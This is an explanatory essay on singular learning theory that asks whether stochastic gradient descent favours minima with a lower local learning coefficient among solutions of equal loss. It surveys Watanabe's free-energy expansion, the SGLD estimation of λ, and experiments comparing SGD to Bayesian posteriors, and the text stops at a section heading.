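# Does SGD prefer solutions with a lower learning coefficient among minima of equal loss?

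## The learning coefficient and what it predicts for minima of equal loss

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that make the network's outputs agree with a set of examples. The loss is the average disagreement over those examples, and a minimum is a parameter setting from which no small change lowers the loss. Most networks learn by some variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD computes the direction in which the loss on a small random batch of examples rises fastest, then moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction.

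A large network usually has a huge number of minima that fit the training data equally well. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a result that a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions, including random labels. Some of these minima compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections doesn't change the function, and if a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values. Other minima reach the same loss through different internal computations. These can agree on all data like the training data but differ on other kinds of input, so it matters which one training finds.

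Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, predicts which minima an idealised Bayesian learner favours when several have equal loss. The learner starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over parameter settings, and reweights it by how well each setting accounts for the data to get the posterior. The theory predicts that the posterior concentrates around the more degenerate minima, meaning those from which the parameters can move in many directions with little or no change in loss. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures this degeneracy, and a lower λ means a more degenerate minimum. This prediction applies to Bayesian learners, and researchers dispute whether SGD has the same preference.

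### Counting the parameters that are almost as good

Take a minimum w*, draw a small ball around it, and let V(ε) be the volume of the parameter settings in the ball whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. Watanabe found the general law that this volume follows as ε goes to zero, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single minimum:

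V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant, λ is a positive rational number, and the multiplicity m is a positive whole number. All logarithms are natural. Since ε is small, a smaller λ gives a larger volume. If m = 1, cutting the tolerance ε by a factor of 100 cuts the volume by a factor of 100^λ.

Levine works two small cases. With one parameter and the loss w², the settings within ε of the minimum fill the interval from −√ε to √ε, which has length 2√ε. So λ = 1/2, and m = 1 because no logarithm appears. Now take two parameters, each between −1 and 1, and the loss a²b². This loss is zero along both axes, and it stays below ε wherever |ab| < √ε. In one quadrant that region consists of a strip of area √ε beside the axis and the area under the curve b = √ε/a, which is √ε · log(1/√ε). Adding up the four quadrants gives

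V(ε) = 4√ε + 2√ε · log(1/ε)

The second term dominates as ε shrinks, so λ is again 1/2, but m = 2. A two-parameter bowl, a² + b², has V(ε) = πε, so λ = 1. At ε = 0.0001, V(ε) is about 0.0003 for the bowl and about 0.22 for a²b², which is some 700 times as large.

A statistical model is regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and the loss curves upward in every direction at its minimum. The nearly optimal settings of a regular model with d parameters fill an ellipsoid whose radii are all proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. Neural networks are not regular, and their λ is at most d/2.

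Minima with exactly the same loss can differ in λ. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with the loss w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero on both axes. Near a point on the axis w₂ = 0, away from the origin, the factor w₁² hardly varies, so the loss behaves like a constant times w₂⁴ and λ = 1/4. Near a point on the other axis, again away from the origin, it behaves like a constant times w₁² and λ = 1/2. The set of minima thus splits into parts, called strata, and λ and m are constant on each. A Bayesian learner with enough data will put most of its posterior mass near the axis with λ = 1/4, even though the loss is zero on both axes.

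λ measures how easily a particular model can maintain a solution as its parameters vary. It is commonly misread as a measure of curvature, but curvature and width enter through the constant c, which a smooth change of coordinates alters without changing λ. Another common misreading is that a low λ implies a simple function. Lau and colleagues give a counterexample in which a model with a single parameter w between 0 and 1 outputs w⁸ times a simple function plus (1 − w⁸) times a random lookup table. If the table is the true function, λ is 1/16, because w⁸ barely changes near w = 0. If the simple function is the true one, λ is 1/2.

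### From volume to posterior odds

Let the loss be the average negative log-probability that the network assigns to the correct answers. With n examples, the posterior then weights each setting by its prior density times exp(−n × loss). Settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing. The posterior mass of a basin, the region around one minimum or a connected set of minima, is therefore roughly exp(−nL) times the prior volume of the settings within 1/n of the minimum, where L is the loss at the bottom. Putting ε = 1/n into the volume law makes that volume proportional to n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1). Minus the logarithm of the mass is the basin's local free energy:

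F = nL + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded as n grows

This is Watanabe's expansion. Unlike the sketch above, his proof has to account for how the loss on a finite sample fluctuates around its expected value. It requires the loss to be real-analytic (locally equal to a convergent power series) and the variance of the log-likelihood ratio to satisfy a bound. The local form also requires w* to be at least as degenerate as any nearby minimum. According to Lau and colleagues, the variance condition holds automatically when the network can represent the true distribution exactly, but nobody knows how reasonable it is for real data. ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero, are not analytic. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) points out that networks with such units would need a separate theory.

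The odds between two basins follow by subtraction. Give basin 1 the values L₁, λ₁ and m₁, and basin 2 the values L₂, λ₂ and m₂. Then

log odds of basin 1 over basin 2 = n(L₂ − L₁) + (λ₂ − λ₁) log n + (m₁ − m₂) log log n + bounded remainder

If the losses are equal, the first term vanishes and the odds grow as n^(λ₂ − λ₁), up to powers of log n. If the two values of λ are also equal, the odds shift slowly toward the basin with the higher multiplicity m as n grows. At n = 10,000, one extra unit of m multiplies the odds by about nine.

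The bounded remainder contains the constant c and the prior mass of each basin, which need not be similar across basins. If λ₂ − λ₁ is 1/2 and basin 2's constant is 1,000 times larger, the posterior favours basin 1 only once √n exceeds 1,000, which takes more than a million examples. *Patterning* (2026) says that λ determines which algorithm the posterior favours among equal-loss alternatives, which is right for large n but can fail at any particular n. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) explicitly allows for this. When losses are equal, the posterior's preference depends on lower-order terms, and it may favour a basin of higher λ for a while before moving to one of lower λ.

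### How equal the losses have to be

Suppose λ is 5 lower in basin 1 than in basin 2, and there are 10,000 examples. The complexity terms then differ by 5 × log 10,000, or about 46 nats (units of log-probability with natural logarithms). If the losses and constants are exactly equal, the odds in favour of basin 1 are 10,000⁵, or 10²⁰, to one.

A small difference in loss can cancel this preference for basin 1, because the loss term is multiplied by n and the complexity term only by log n. If basin 2's loss is lower by 46/10,000, or 0.0046 nats per example, neither basin is preferred. If it is lower by 0.01, basin 2 is favored by 54 nats, and if it is lower by only 0.001, basin 1 is still favored by 36. So for this difference in λ and this n, two losses count as equal only if they differ by less than about 0.0046 nats per example, and that tolerance shrinks as the dataset grows.

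| Examples (n) | Worth of a difference of 5 in λ (nats) | Loss difference that cancels it (nats per example) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 34.5 | 0.035 |
| 10,000 | 46.1 | 0.0046 |
| 100,000 | 57.6 | 0.00058 |
| 1,000,000 | 69.1 | 0.000069 |

At 10,000 examples, the difference between final losses of 0.02 and 0.03 is large enough to determine which solution the formula favors, even though the two training runs look alike on a plot. If the solution with loss 0.02 has the higher λ, the formula still favors it. Finding SGD at that solution is therefore consistent with the theory, while finding it at the lower-λ solution would be a departure from it.

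When two solutions compute different functions and have equal loss only on average over all possible data, their losses on any actual dataset will differ by chance. If the difference in log-probability has a standard deviation of 0.5 from one example to the next, the total difference over 10,000 examples is typically about 0.5 × √10,000 = 50 nats, which is as large as the λ term. The clean test cases are those in which both solutions give the same outputs on all data from the training distribution, so their losses match on every example.

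Chen, Lau, Mendel and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested whether the formula, which holds as n goes to infinity, is accurate at a few hundred examples. Their network passes six inputs through two hidden dimensions, and its solutions are geometric arrangements of six weight vectors in the plane. The pentagon arrangement has a λ of 7 and a loss of 0.06874, while the hexagon has a λ of 8.5 and a loss of 0.04819. The formula predicts that the posterior favours the pentagon on small datasets and switches to the hexagon near n = 600. They drew posterior samples for ten datasets at each size and found the switch between 600 and 700. They could not classify the samples reliably below 400 examples, and they advise against reading much into the match. The result is good support for the formula as a description of a posterior,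 in one small model. It also confirms that a small difference in loss can outweigh a lower λ, since a difference of 0.02 outweighed an advantage of 1.5 in λ with well under a thousand examples. Chen and colleagues never saw an SGD run make the same switch, and they stress that a transition of the posterior need not have a counterpart in training.

### Three claims about SGD

Watanabe's theorem concerns Bayesian learning as the number of training examples, n, grows, and its λ belongs to the population loss, the expected loss on fresh data. SGD runs on one fixed dataset, follows the gradient of the training loss, and stops at a single parameter setting. Training for longer does not increase n, so it does not make the formula more accurate. A setting that memorises mislabelled examples may be a minimum of the training loss but not of the population loss, in which case the theoretical λ is not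 defined there. The path of SGD also depends on the choice of coordinates, which does not affect λ.

Levine describes the theory as exact for Bayesian learning and lists how gradient descent selects solutions as a central open question. Lau and colleagues note that the bias toward low λ has a rigorous basis only for Bayesian learning, but suspect it also holds for SGD. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* finds that a version of SGD with added Gaussian noise drifts from less singular strata toward more singular ones, though it starts from the view that there is little a priori reason to expect practical training methods to prefer singular solutions.

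Arguments about whether SGD nevertheless behaves like the posterior often run together three claims of very different strength.

The endpoint claim, that SGD tends to finish at settings with low λ, is the easiest to support and the least informative. In a network with many more parameters than it needs, nearly every minimum has a λ far below d/2, so a learner that picked among the minima without regard to λ would also finish at low values.

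The title question concerns the preference claim, which is that among solutions of equal loss, SGD reaches the one with the lower λ more often. Testing this requires at least two known solutions, a check that their losses agree within the tolerance above, and a count of how often SGD reaches each one over many runs. If SGD reached the lower-λ solution in sixty runs out of a hundred, and this was not due to chance, that would be enough to establish the claim for that task.

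The scaling claim, that the odds follow the power of n given by the formula, is far more demanding. If the two basins differ by 5 in λ, doubling the dataset should multiply the odds by 32. At 10,000 examples, a single run ending in the higher-λ basin would then come close to refuting the claim, unless the constants were extremely unequal. If they differ by 1/2, doubling the dataset should multiply the odds by only 1.4, which would raise the lower-λ basin's share from 50% of runs to 59%. Detecting a shift of that size takes several hundred runs at each dataset size.

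Evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one. If the low-λ basin happens to cover more of the region where training starts, SGD will reach it more often and the preference claim will be true on that task, but the odds of reaching it could still be the same at every n.

### Estimating λ in a trained network

An exact value of λ requires a technique from algebraic geometry, the resolution of singularities, that is feasible only for a few kinds of model. Experiments on trained networks rely on an estimate, λ̂. The method comes from Lau and colleagues, who built on a 2013 theorem of Watanabe's. The idea is to let the parameters wander randomly around the endpoint w* and measure how far the average loss rises. The parameters wander according to the distribution

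p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

where L(w) is the training loss at w. This is a tempered posterior, one in which a power flattens the likelihood. The power is β, the inverse temperature, and Watanabe's theorem sets it at 1/log n. The number γ is the localization strength, which pulls the parameters back toward w* so that the measurement stays local. The estimate is then

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss under p − loss at w*)

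This works because of the volume law. If m = 1, the amount of volume at excess loss ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Weighting that volume by exp(−nβε) gives the excess loss a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the mean by nβ recovers λ. With 10,000 examples, β is about 0.109, so a minimum with λ = 50 gives an average excess loss of 0.046.

Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is SGD with added Gaussian noise, and they add the pull toward w*. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a variant that adapts the step size to each parameter. If the step size is too small, the chain doesn't spread out enough and the estimate is too low. Too large a step makes the chain unstable, which makes the estimate too high or causes the run to fail. λ̂ can also be negative if w* is not a minimum or if the chain moves into a region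 of lower loss. A stronger pull keeps the chain from moving there, but if the pull is too strong, the estimate reflects the pull instead of the loss. Lau and colleagues recommend a γ between 1 and 10, small steps, and a chain long enough for the loss to level off. In their experiments, they discarded the first 90% of every chain.

The accuracy of λ̂ has mainly been tested on deep linear networks, which are products of weight matrices with no nonlinearities between them, and whose exact learning coefficients are known. Lau and colleagues found close agreement with the exact values in such networks with up to 100 million parameters, both at true minima and at minima found by SGD. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, added a comparison on a small ReLU network, where SGLD gave nearly the same estimates as a slower sampler that uses the whole dataset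 at every step. This agreement doesn't show that either sampler is accurate. Furman and Lau said that accuracy could not be checked on deep nonlinear networks, for which no exact values existed.

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) later pointed out, in *From Global to Local*, that the earlier comparison used the smallest λ anywhere on the set of minima, which is only a lower bound for the λ at the point under test. They constructed deep linear networks in which λ at the point itself is known exactly. SGLD's estimates were accurate at typical minima but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. In networks of about 10 million parameters, the step sizes that brought the average error near zero also made a significant fraction of the chains diverge. The sampler with adaptive steps tolerated a wider range of step sizes but overestimated λ at typical minima. None of these samplers has been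 proven to converge on such losses, because the usual proofs assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance, and the loss of a deep linear network breaks that assumption.

SGLD estimates also had large errors in a very small nonlinear model. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) computed exact values of λ for two-parameter networks with a power of the input as activation, then estimated λ using SGLD with one fixed choice of settings. With squaring as the activation, the true λ falls from 0.75 at depth one to 0.024 at depth five, while the estimates fall from 0.677 to 0.006, so the shortfall grows from 9.7% to 75.2%. A better choice of settings might well have narrowed it, but in a real network there is no exact value to tune against.

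For this reason, careful studies compare estimates and put little weight on any single one. Lau and colleagues calibrate the sampler once for a set of experiments and hold step size, localization strength and chain length fixed for every network in it. Any error from these settings then affects all the networks in roughly the same way, so the ranking holds even where the values are off. Hitchcock and Hoogland score samplers by the share of pairs that the estimates rank correctly. In the two-parameter networks, the estimates for each activation fall with depth, as the true values do, but the ranking across activations is sometimes wrong. At depth two, networks with true values of 0.188 and 0.150 had estimates of 0.081 and 0.093, respectively.

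Keeping SGLD's settings fixed cannot remove an error that depends on λ. If SGLD underestimates λ at very degenerate minima and is about right at ordinary ones, it will usually rank the two correctly but exaggerate the difference in λ between them. That is tolerable for the preference claim, which depends only on the order. It is a serious problem for the scaling claim, because the predicted odds have the difference in λ as an exponent. With 10,000 examples, an error of 1 in that difference changes the predicted odds by a factor of 10,000.

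## The view that SGD samples solutions roughly as a Bayesian posterior does

If SGD sampled parameters as if from the Bayesian posterior, its preference among equal-loss minima would follow from Watanabe's theorem, without a separate theory of training. The idea comes from statistical physics. Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with random noise added at every step, equally strong in every direction and at every place. After a long enough run, the probability of finding the parameters at w is proportional to exp(−L(w)/T), where the temperature T grows with the noise. At T = 1/n, and with the prior added to the loss as an extra term, this distribution is the posterior for n examples.

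A preference for low λ doesn't require exactly that temperature. The calculation behind the free energy formula still holds with 1/T in place of n, so at equal loss a basin's share of the probability is proportional to T^λ, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. At T = 0.0001, a basin whose λ is lower by 1/2 would hold 100 times as much probability. SGD could therefore approximate the posterior poorly and still favour degenerate minima, if its noise is enough like Langevin noise and training lasts long enough for the parameters to move between basins.

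Both conditions are doubtful. SGD's noise comes from the random choice of examples in each batch, so it varies with the model's weights and is stronger in some directions than in others. Smith and Le (2017) pointed out in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* that SGD would follow the Langevin equation if the covariance of its gradients were constant and the same in all directions.

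### SGD around a single minimum

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out what happens without the second of those requirements. They studied SGD with a constant learning rate (step size) after it has arrived near a minimum. The parameters keep moving because each batch pushes them in a slightly different direction, and over time their positions form a distribution. Mandt and colleagues examined how closely that distribution can match the posterior.

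They assumed that the gradient noise is Gaussian, that its covariance is constant over the cloud, that the steps are small enough to treat time as continuous, and that the loss is a quadratic bowl curving upward in every direction. The cloud is then a Gaussian whose covariance Σ satisfies

ΣA + AΣ = (η/S) · C

Here A is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss), C is the covariance of the per-example gradients, η is the learning rate and S is the batch size. The posterior around the same minimum is a Gaussian with covariance A⁻¹/n. With one parameter, SGD's distribution matches this posterior when η = 2S/(nC). With d parameters, a single learning rate usually cannot match the posterior in every direction, and the best compromise is η = 2(S/n) · d/Tr(C), where Tr(C) is the sum of the gradient noise variances. An exact match requires rescaling the steps by a matrix proportional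 to the inverse of C. In linear and logistic regression, Mandt and colleagues found distributions close to their predictions.

Ordinary SGD has no such rescaling, and its distribution can differ greatly from the posterior. Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018) noted in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* that when the loss is a negative log-probability, C equals A near a minimum. The equation then gives Σ = η/(2S) times the identity matrix, so SGD's cloud is round. If the loss curves 100 times as strongly in one direction as in another, the posterior is ten times as wide along the flatter direction, while SGD's cloud is equally wide along both.

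For the question of λ, though, the assumption of a bowl-shaped loss is the bigger limitation. A minimum that curves upward in every direction has λ = d/2, so all the minima in this theory have the same λ. The theory also covers only one minimum at a time. Mandt and colleagues noted that the time a noisy process needs to leave a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the surrounding barrier. A run that crosses no barrier in the time available cannot visit basins in the proportions given by the Langevin distribution.

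### Counting how often training finds each function

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, counted outcomes over many separate runs instead of relying on a theory of noise. Their main task was to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, with 10,000 training images and 100 test images. They defined a function as one labelling of the 100 test images, so 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, functions could fit the training set. In each of a million runs, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units from random starting weights, stopped after the first pass through the data that left no training errors, and recorded which function the network had reached.

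For the Bayesian side, Mingard and colleagues drew a million samples from the posterior of a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that a random network approaches as its layers become infinitely wide. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability in both the SGD and Bayesian samples. A function's frequencies in the two samples typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. They also found strong correlations for convolutional networks, for a recurrent network trained on film reviews, and for Adam and other variants of SGD.

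They explained this by comparing two volumes. The Bayesian probability of a function is the volume of parameter space that produces it, while SGD's probability is the volume of starting points from which training reaches it. If the first volume varies over many orders of magnitude between functions, the second will probably vary with it, because a search from a random start tends to reach larger regions first. They did not attribute the result to SGD having reached a steady state. They warned that such analogies may hold only on prohibitively long timescales, and most of their runs stopped as soon as the training errors disappeared.

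That explanation works best when the differences in volume are enormous, and Mingard and colleagues found weaker agreement when they made the differences smaller. After they randomised 20% of the training labels, the functions common to both samples accounted for 99.3% of the Bayesian draws but only 24.3% of the training runs. Average test error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. This matters for λ because the relevant differences in volume are often modest, such as the factor of 100 for a difference of 1/2 in λ. Batch size and learning rate could easily change SGD's frequencies by a large part of that factor. With Adam, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and quadrupling the learning rate then reduced it to 2.14%.

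The experiment didn't measure λ. A function's probability adds up the volume of every parameter setting that gives the right labels, so it depends on the prior and the constant in the volume law as well as on the exponent λ. The losses weren't equal either, since two networks can classify every training image correctly with quite different losses. The Gaussian process is also an awkward reference. Mingard and colleagues cite a proof that for linear regression, gradient descent from Gaussian starting weights gives exact posterior samples, and very wide networks can behave like linear models during training. But under squared-error loss, a model that is linear in its parameters has the same curvature everywhere, so all its minima have the same λ, and its agreement with the posterior can't show whether SGD prefers a lower λ.

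Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, objected that the comparison relies on infinite width and so doesn't apply to practical networks. Mingard and colleagues had chosen wide layers for this reason and cited evidence that the approximation is accurate at finite width. Peleg and Hein avoided the infinite-width approximation by drawing random weights for a small convolutional network and keeping only those that classified every training example correctly. This is exact sampling from a posterior with an all-or-nothing likelihood. On 16 images of zeros and sevens, the 2,000 networks they kept had an average test accuracy of 82.8%, while networks trained with SGD from standard starting weights reached 96.3%.

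Chiang and colleagues had earlier found the two methods similar. Peleg and Hein traced this to large starting weights, which leave the gradients so small that SGD practically stops once it has fitted the data. With those starting weights, their own SGD runs averaged only 83.6%. They concluded that properly trained networks reach functions that occupy a small part of the volume with zero training error. This is strong evidence against the claim that SGD samples that volume evenly, but weaker evidence about minima of equal loss, because SGD went on to reach larger margins, and so lower normalised losses, than the random networks had. A posterior based on the loss itself would also favour networks with larger margins.

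Sixteen images is also very little data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) extended the comparison to training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images with ten classes. Randomly guessing weights would never fit that many images, so Pakman and colleagues used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics, to estimate how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. Across three architectures and two datasets, the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. Mingard and colleagues had similarly found that the correlation tightened between 1,000 and 20,000 examples. The Bayesian view may well be more accurate at realistic dataset sizes than the small-sample results suggest. But Pakman and colleagues compared accuracies, which is a looser test than comparing functions one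 by one, and their weights could only be +1 or −1, so their networks have no continuous neighbourhood around a minimum and therefore no λ.

### A steady state for degenerate minima

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, brought λ directly into the argument. They aimed to do for degenerate minima what Mandt and colleagues had done for bowl-shaped ones. They start by comparing how far the weights travel with Brownian motion, in which a particle's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to t^(1/2) over time t. Network weights under SGD often move faster than this early in training and more slowly later. They attribute the slowdown to degeneracy and model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which dead ends and narrow channels slow a particle down.

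They then follow the probability density p(w, t) of many runs at once. The usual equation for such a density is the Fokker–Planck equation, which combines random spreading with a drift down the gradient. To get slow diffusion they replace the ordinary time derivative with a fractional one of order α, between 0 and 1. A fractional derivative averages over past rates of change and gives distant ones less weight. The equation is

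∂ₜ^α p = ∇·(D∇p + γp∇L)

where D is the diffusion coefficient and γ is the strength of the drift. (The paper has a minus sign before γ, but its later results need a plus.)

λ enters as a fractal dimension. In a porous material, the fractal dimension is the exponent with which the volume of the pores shrinks as one looks at smaller scales. Since λ is the exponent with which the low-loss volume shrinks with the tolerance, Hennick and De Baerdemacker let it play the same role. The match is loose, because the tolerance is a height in loss and not a distance. In a bowl with d parameters, volume grows as the power d of distance but as the power d/2 of loss. They acknowledge the difference in gauge and treat λ as the dimension anyway.

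A second exponent, the spectral dimension d_s, describes how quickly the process spreads. The volume it has reached by time t grows as t^(d_s/2). A relation from the physics of porous media, due to Alexander and Orbach, connects the two exponents to the distance travelled:

distance ∝ t^(1/d_walk), with d_walk = 2λ/d_s

The effective diffusion coefficient follows by averaging over patches of some chosen size ξ. It is ξ² divided by the time needed to cross the patch, and that time is proportional to ξ^(d_walk), so

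D_ξ = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s)

In a steady state the density no longer changes and the left side of the equation is zero. If D_ξ is also constant over some region, the solution there is

p_s(w) ∝ exp(−γL(w)/D_ξ)

This is the Langevin distribution again, with D_ξ/γ as the temperature. The fractional derivative has dropped out, so the slow diffusion that motivated the theory affects the result only through the value of D_ξ. With γ = 1 and L the average log loss on n examples, the likelihood is exp(−nL), and p_s is the likelihood raised to the power 1/(nD_ξ), which is a tempered posterior with a flat prior. Raising SGD's distribution to the power nD_ξ and multiplying by the prior recovers the true posterior. Hennick and De Baerdemacker interpret the tempering as a correction for accessibility. In their view, training cannot reach some areas in practice, so SGD's solutions are more concentrated in other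 areas than the posterior is.

If this is right, it counts against the scaling claim, though the preference claim could still hold. The steady state has 1/D_ξ where the posterior has n, so the strength of any preference for low λ would depend on the noise and not on the number of examples. Doubling the dataset at the same learning rate and batch size would leave the preference equally strong, unless the extra data changed D_ξ.

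Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the diffusion model on language models, image classifiers and small digit-recognition networks. Power laws fitted the distance travelled with r² of 0.98 or higher for the six larger models. The link to λ is less secure, because they calculated d_s by multiplying the fitted slope of log distance against log time by 2λ̂. A good fit therefore confirms the power law but does not test the Alexander–Orbach relation. Their result that d_s never exceeds λ in late training does not test it either, since with d_s calculated this way, the result only means that the slope is at most 1/2, which is the definition of slow diffusion. In 50 runs of one digit network from different starting weights, λ̂ stayed between about 18 and 24, while d_s ranged from −0.3 to 15.5.

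### The two-moons experiment

The direct comparison with a posterior uses a much smaller problem, the two-moons dataset. Its points form two interlocking crescents in the plane, and the task is to classify each point by crescent. Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units on 512 points, from 500 random starting positions, and discarded the runs that did not converge. They computed λ̂ at each remaining endpoint, grouped the solutions into clusters, and used SGLD to approximate the posterior mass of each cluster.

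The histogram of λ̂ is concentrated at low values. A larger share of SGD's solutions than of the posterior's also fell into one cluster, labelled C1. After tempering with ξ = 0.5, the two distributions nearly coincided, with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of 0.009, which is about the divergence between a 50–50 split and a 57–43 split across two clusters. Taken at face value, this is the closest match reported between SGD and a posterior in a study that also measured λ̂.

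The histogram supports only the endpoint claim, because the experiment didn't include a set of equal-loss solutions with higher λ. The λ̂ estimates may also reflect the sampler's settings more than the loss, because Hennick and De Baerdemacker ran a single chain of 400 draws, discarded none, and set the localization strength to 100, ten times the maximum Lau and colleagues recommend.

The agreement after tempering depends on ξ, and the theory doesn't determine its value. Hennick and De Baerdemacker tried a range of values and compared the KL divergence between the observed SGD distribution and the theoretical one. They then reported the KL divergence between the tempered SGD distribution and the posterior, which is nearly the same comparison. When there are few clusters, adjusting one exponent can greatly improve the fit. If there are two, and SGD and the posterior rank them in the same order,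 some exponent will always make the shares match exactly. A real test would be to fix ξ under one set of training conditions and then use it to predict the cluster shares at another learning rate or batch size.

ξ also has a stranger effect. If it is greater than 1, D_ξ falls as λ rises, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker do describe diffusion as faster where λ is low. If ξ is less than 1, as in the experiment, D_ξ rises with λ. Take d_s = 10 and let λ go from 10 to 20. At ξ = 2 the coefficient drops from 1 to 1/4, and at ξ = 0.5 it increases from 1 to 4. So the fitted constant settles the direction in which λ acts as well as the strength of the effect, and whether ξ is above or below 1 depends on the units in which one measures distance between weights.

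The reference distribution is no more independent. SGLD is a gradient method that explores outward from its starting point, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker started it at the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest λ̂ because, they said, the posterior will concentrate there. Watanabe's theorem predicts this for a large enough dataset, but with 512 examples the constants may still matter, and starting the chains there biases the reference toward the expected answer. Unless the chains moved freely between clusters, the share of samples in each cluster partly reflects where the chains began. Samplers that can cross barriers, or many chains started from points unrelated to SGD, would give a better reference, and this network is small enough to make trying them reasonable.

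### Choosing between regions

Even with a perfect reference, the theory would be weak support for the claim that SGD prefers solutions with a lower learning coefficient λ. The steady-state formula describes how solutions spread out within a region where D_ξ is constant, and since D_ξ depends on λ, λ must be constant there too. Two minima with different λ belong to different regions, and the formula doesn't determine the total probability of each region. The clusters in the two-moons experiment are separate groups of solutions, so applying the formula across them goes beyond what Hennick and De Baerdemacker proved.

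The same equation can be solved across two regions in a simple case. Suppose there is one parameter, with a minimum in each region. The two minima have equal loss, the diffusion coefficients are D₁ and D₂, and a barrier of height Δ stands on the border. With no net flow between the regions, the steady state satisfies

density at minimum 2 / density at minimum 1 = exp(γΔ(1/D₂ − 1/D₁))

The minimum with slower diffusion has the higher density, by a factor that depends exponentially on the height of the barrier. If D_ξ is the right coefficient, λ affects which minimum is favored, but so does Δ, which λ does not measure. Which minimum is favored also depends on whether ξ is above or below 1.

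Treating diffusion as a single number is another weak point. Hennick and De Baerdemacker start from a noise matrix proportional to the Hessian, most of whose eigenvalues are close to zero late in training. They prove that the difference between this matrix and a multiple of the identity becomes arbitrarily small as the learning rate falls or the batch size grows. But the whole matrix shrinks to zero in that limit, and the ratio between the noise in its strongest and weakest directions stays the same. If the noise is proportional to the Hessian, it is nearly absent along the flat directions that make a minimum degenerate.

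The shape of the noise seems to influence where training ends. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to tell aeroplanes from cars on 500 images, 50 times with SGD and 50 times with Langevin noise of the same size in each parameter but no correlations between parameters. On average, the SGD runs finished in wider minima. This shows that SGD's noise is not interchangeable with the noise of a posterior sampler. However, Zhang and colleagues measured width by the larger eigenvalues of the Hessian, which measure curvature, so the result doesn't carry over to λ. More recently, Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier proved for a broad class of noisy gradient methods that the structure of the noise affects their slow movement along the set of zero-loss solutions (*Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, 2026).

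Hennick and De Baerdemacker's published abstract restricts their result to "vanilla SGD" and to the local steady state "(if it exists)". They say the theory doesn't cover adaptive optimizers such as Adam, whose spectral dimension can change during training. The theory also assumes that an approximate steady state exists, and they acknowledge that label noise could keep the distribution flowing indefinitely. They prove that if the distance travelled has even a small component that grows in proportion to time, there is no stationary distribution unless something bounds the space.

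They defend the assumption on the grounds that it is common in work on SGD and that, with a small or suitably decreasing learning rate, SGD approaches points where the gradient is small. SGD does approach such points, but a run can settle near one without sampling from a steady state. It may stop in the first basin it enters, and then the spread of endpoints over many runs reflects where the runs started. The two-moons experiment makes 200 passes through 512 points in batches of 128, which is only 800 steps. Hennick and De Baerdemacker leave the time SGD needs to reach equilibrium to future work, and without an estimate there is little reason to think 800 steps are enough.

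## The view that gradient noise moves training toward more degenerate minima within reach

A commenter under the post *My impression of singular learning theory* accepted that posterior mass gathers around singular points as data accumulates, but doubted that this matters for real networks. The commenter could see why SGD would settle in broad basins, but did not see a mechanism that would draw it to the "weird points where many broad basins intersect". The focus on these points is what singular learning theory adds to older ideas about flat minima.

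Another commenter gave the example of a two-parameter model that outputs θ₁θ₂x when the right answer is always zero, so the loss is θ₁²θ₂², the same as Levine's a²b². The minima are the two axes. They all have λ = 1/2, and only the point where the axes cross has m = 2. The gradient is zero everywhere on the axes, so gradient descent without noise stops at the first minimum it reaches, and only noise can then move training to the crossing.

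The reply to this objection requires only that noise moves the parameters along a connected set of minima and that this motion tends toward lower λ. This is a weaker claim than posterior sampling, because SGD need not visit basins in the posterior's proportions or settle into a tempered posterior, as Hennick and De Baerdemacker argued it does. The claim covers only the minima that training can reach by continuous motion from the first minimum it finds.

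### Why noise causes a drift

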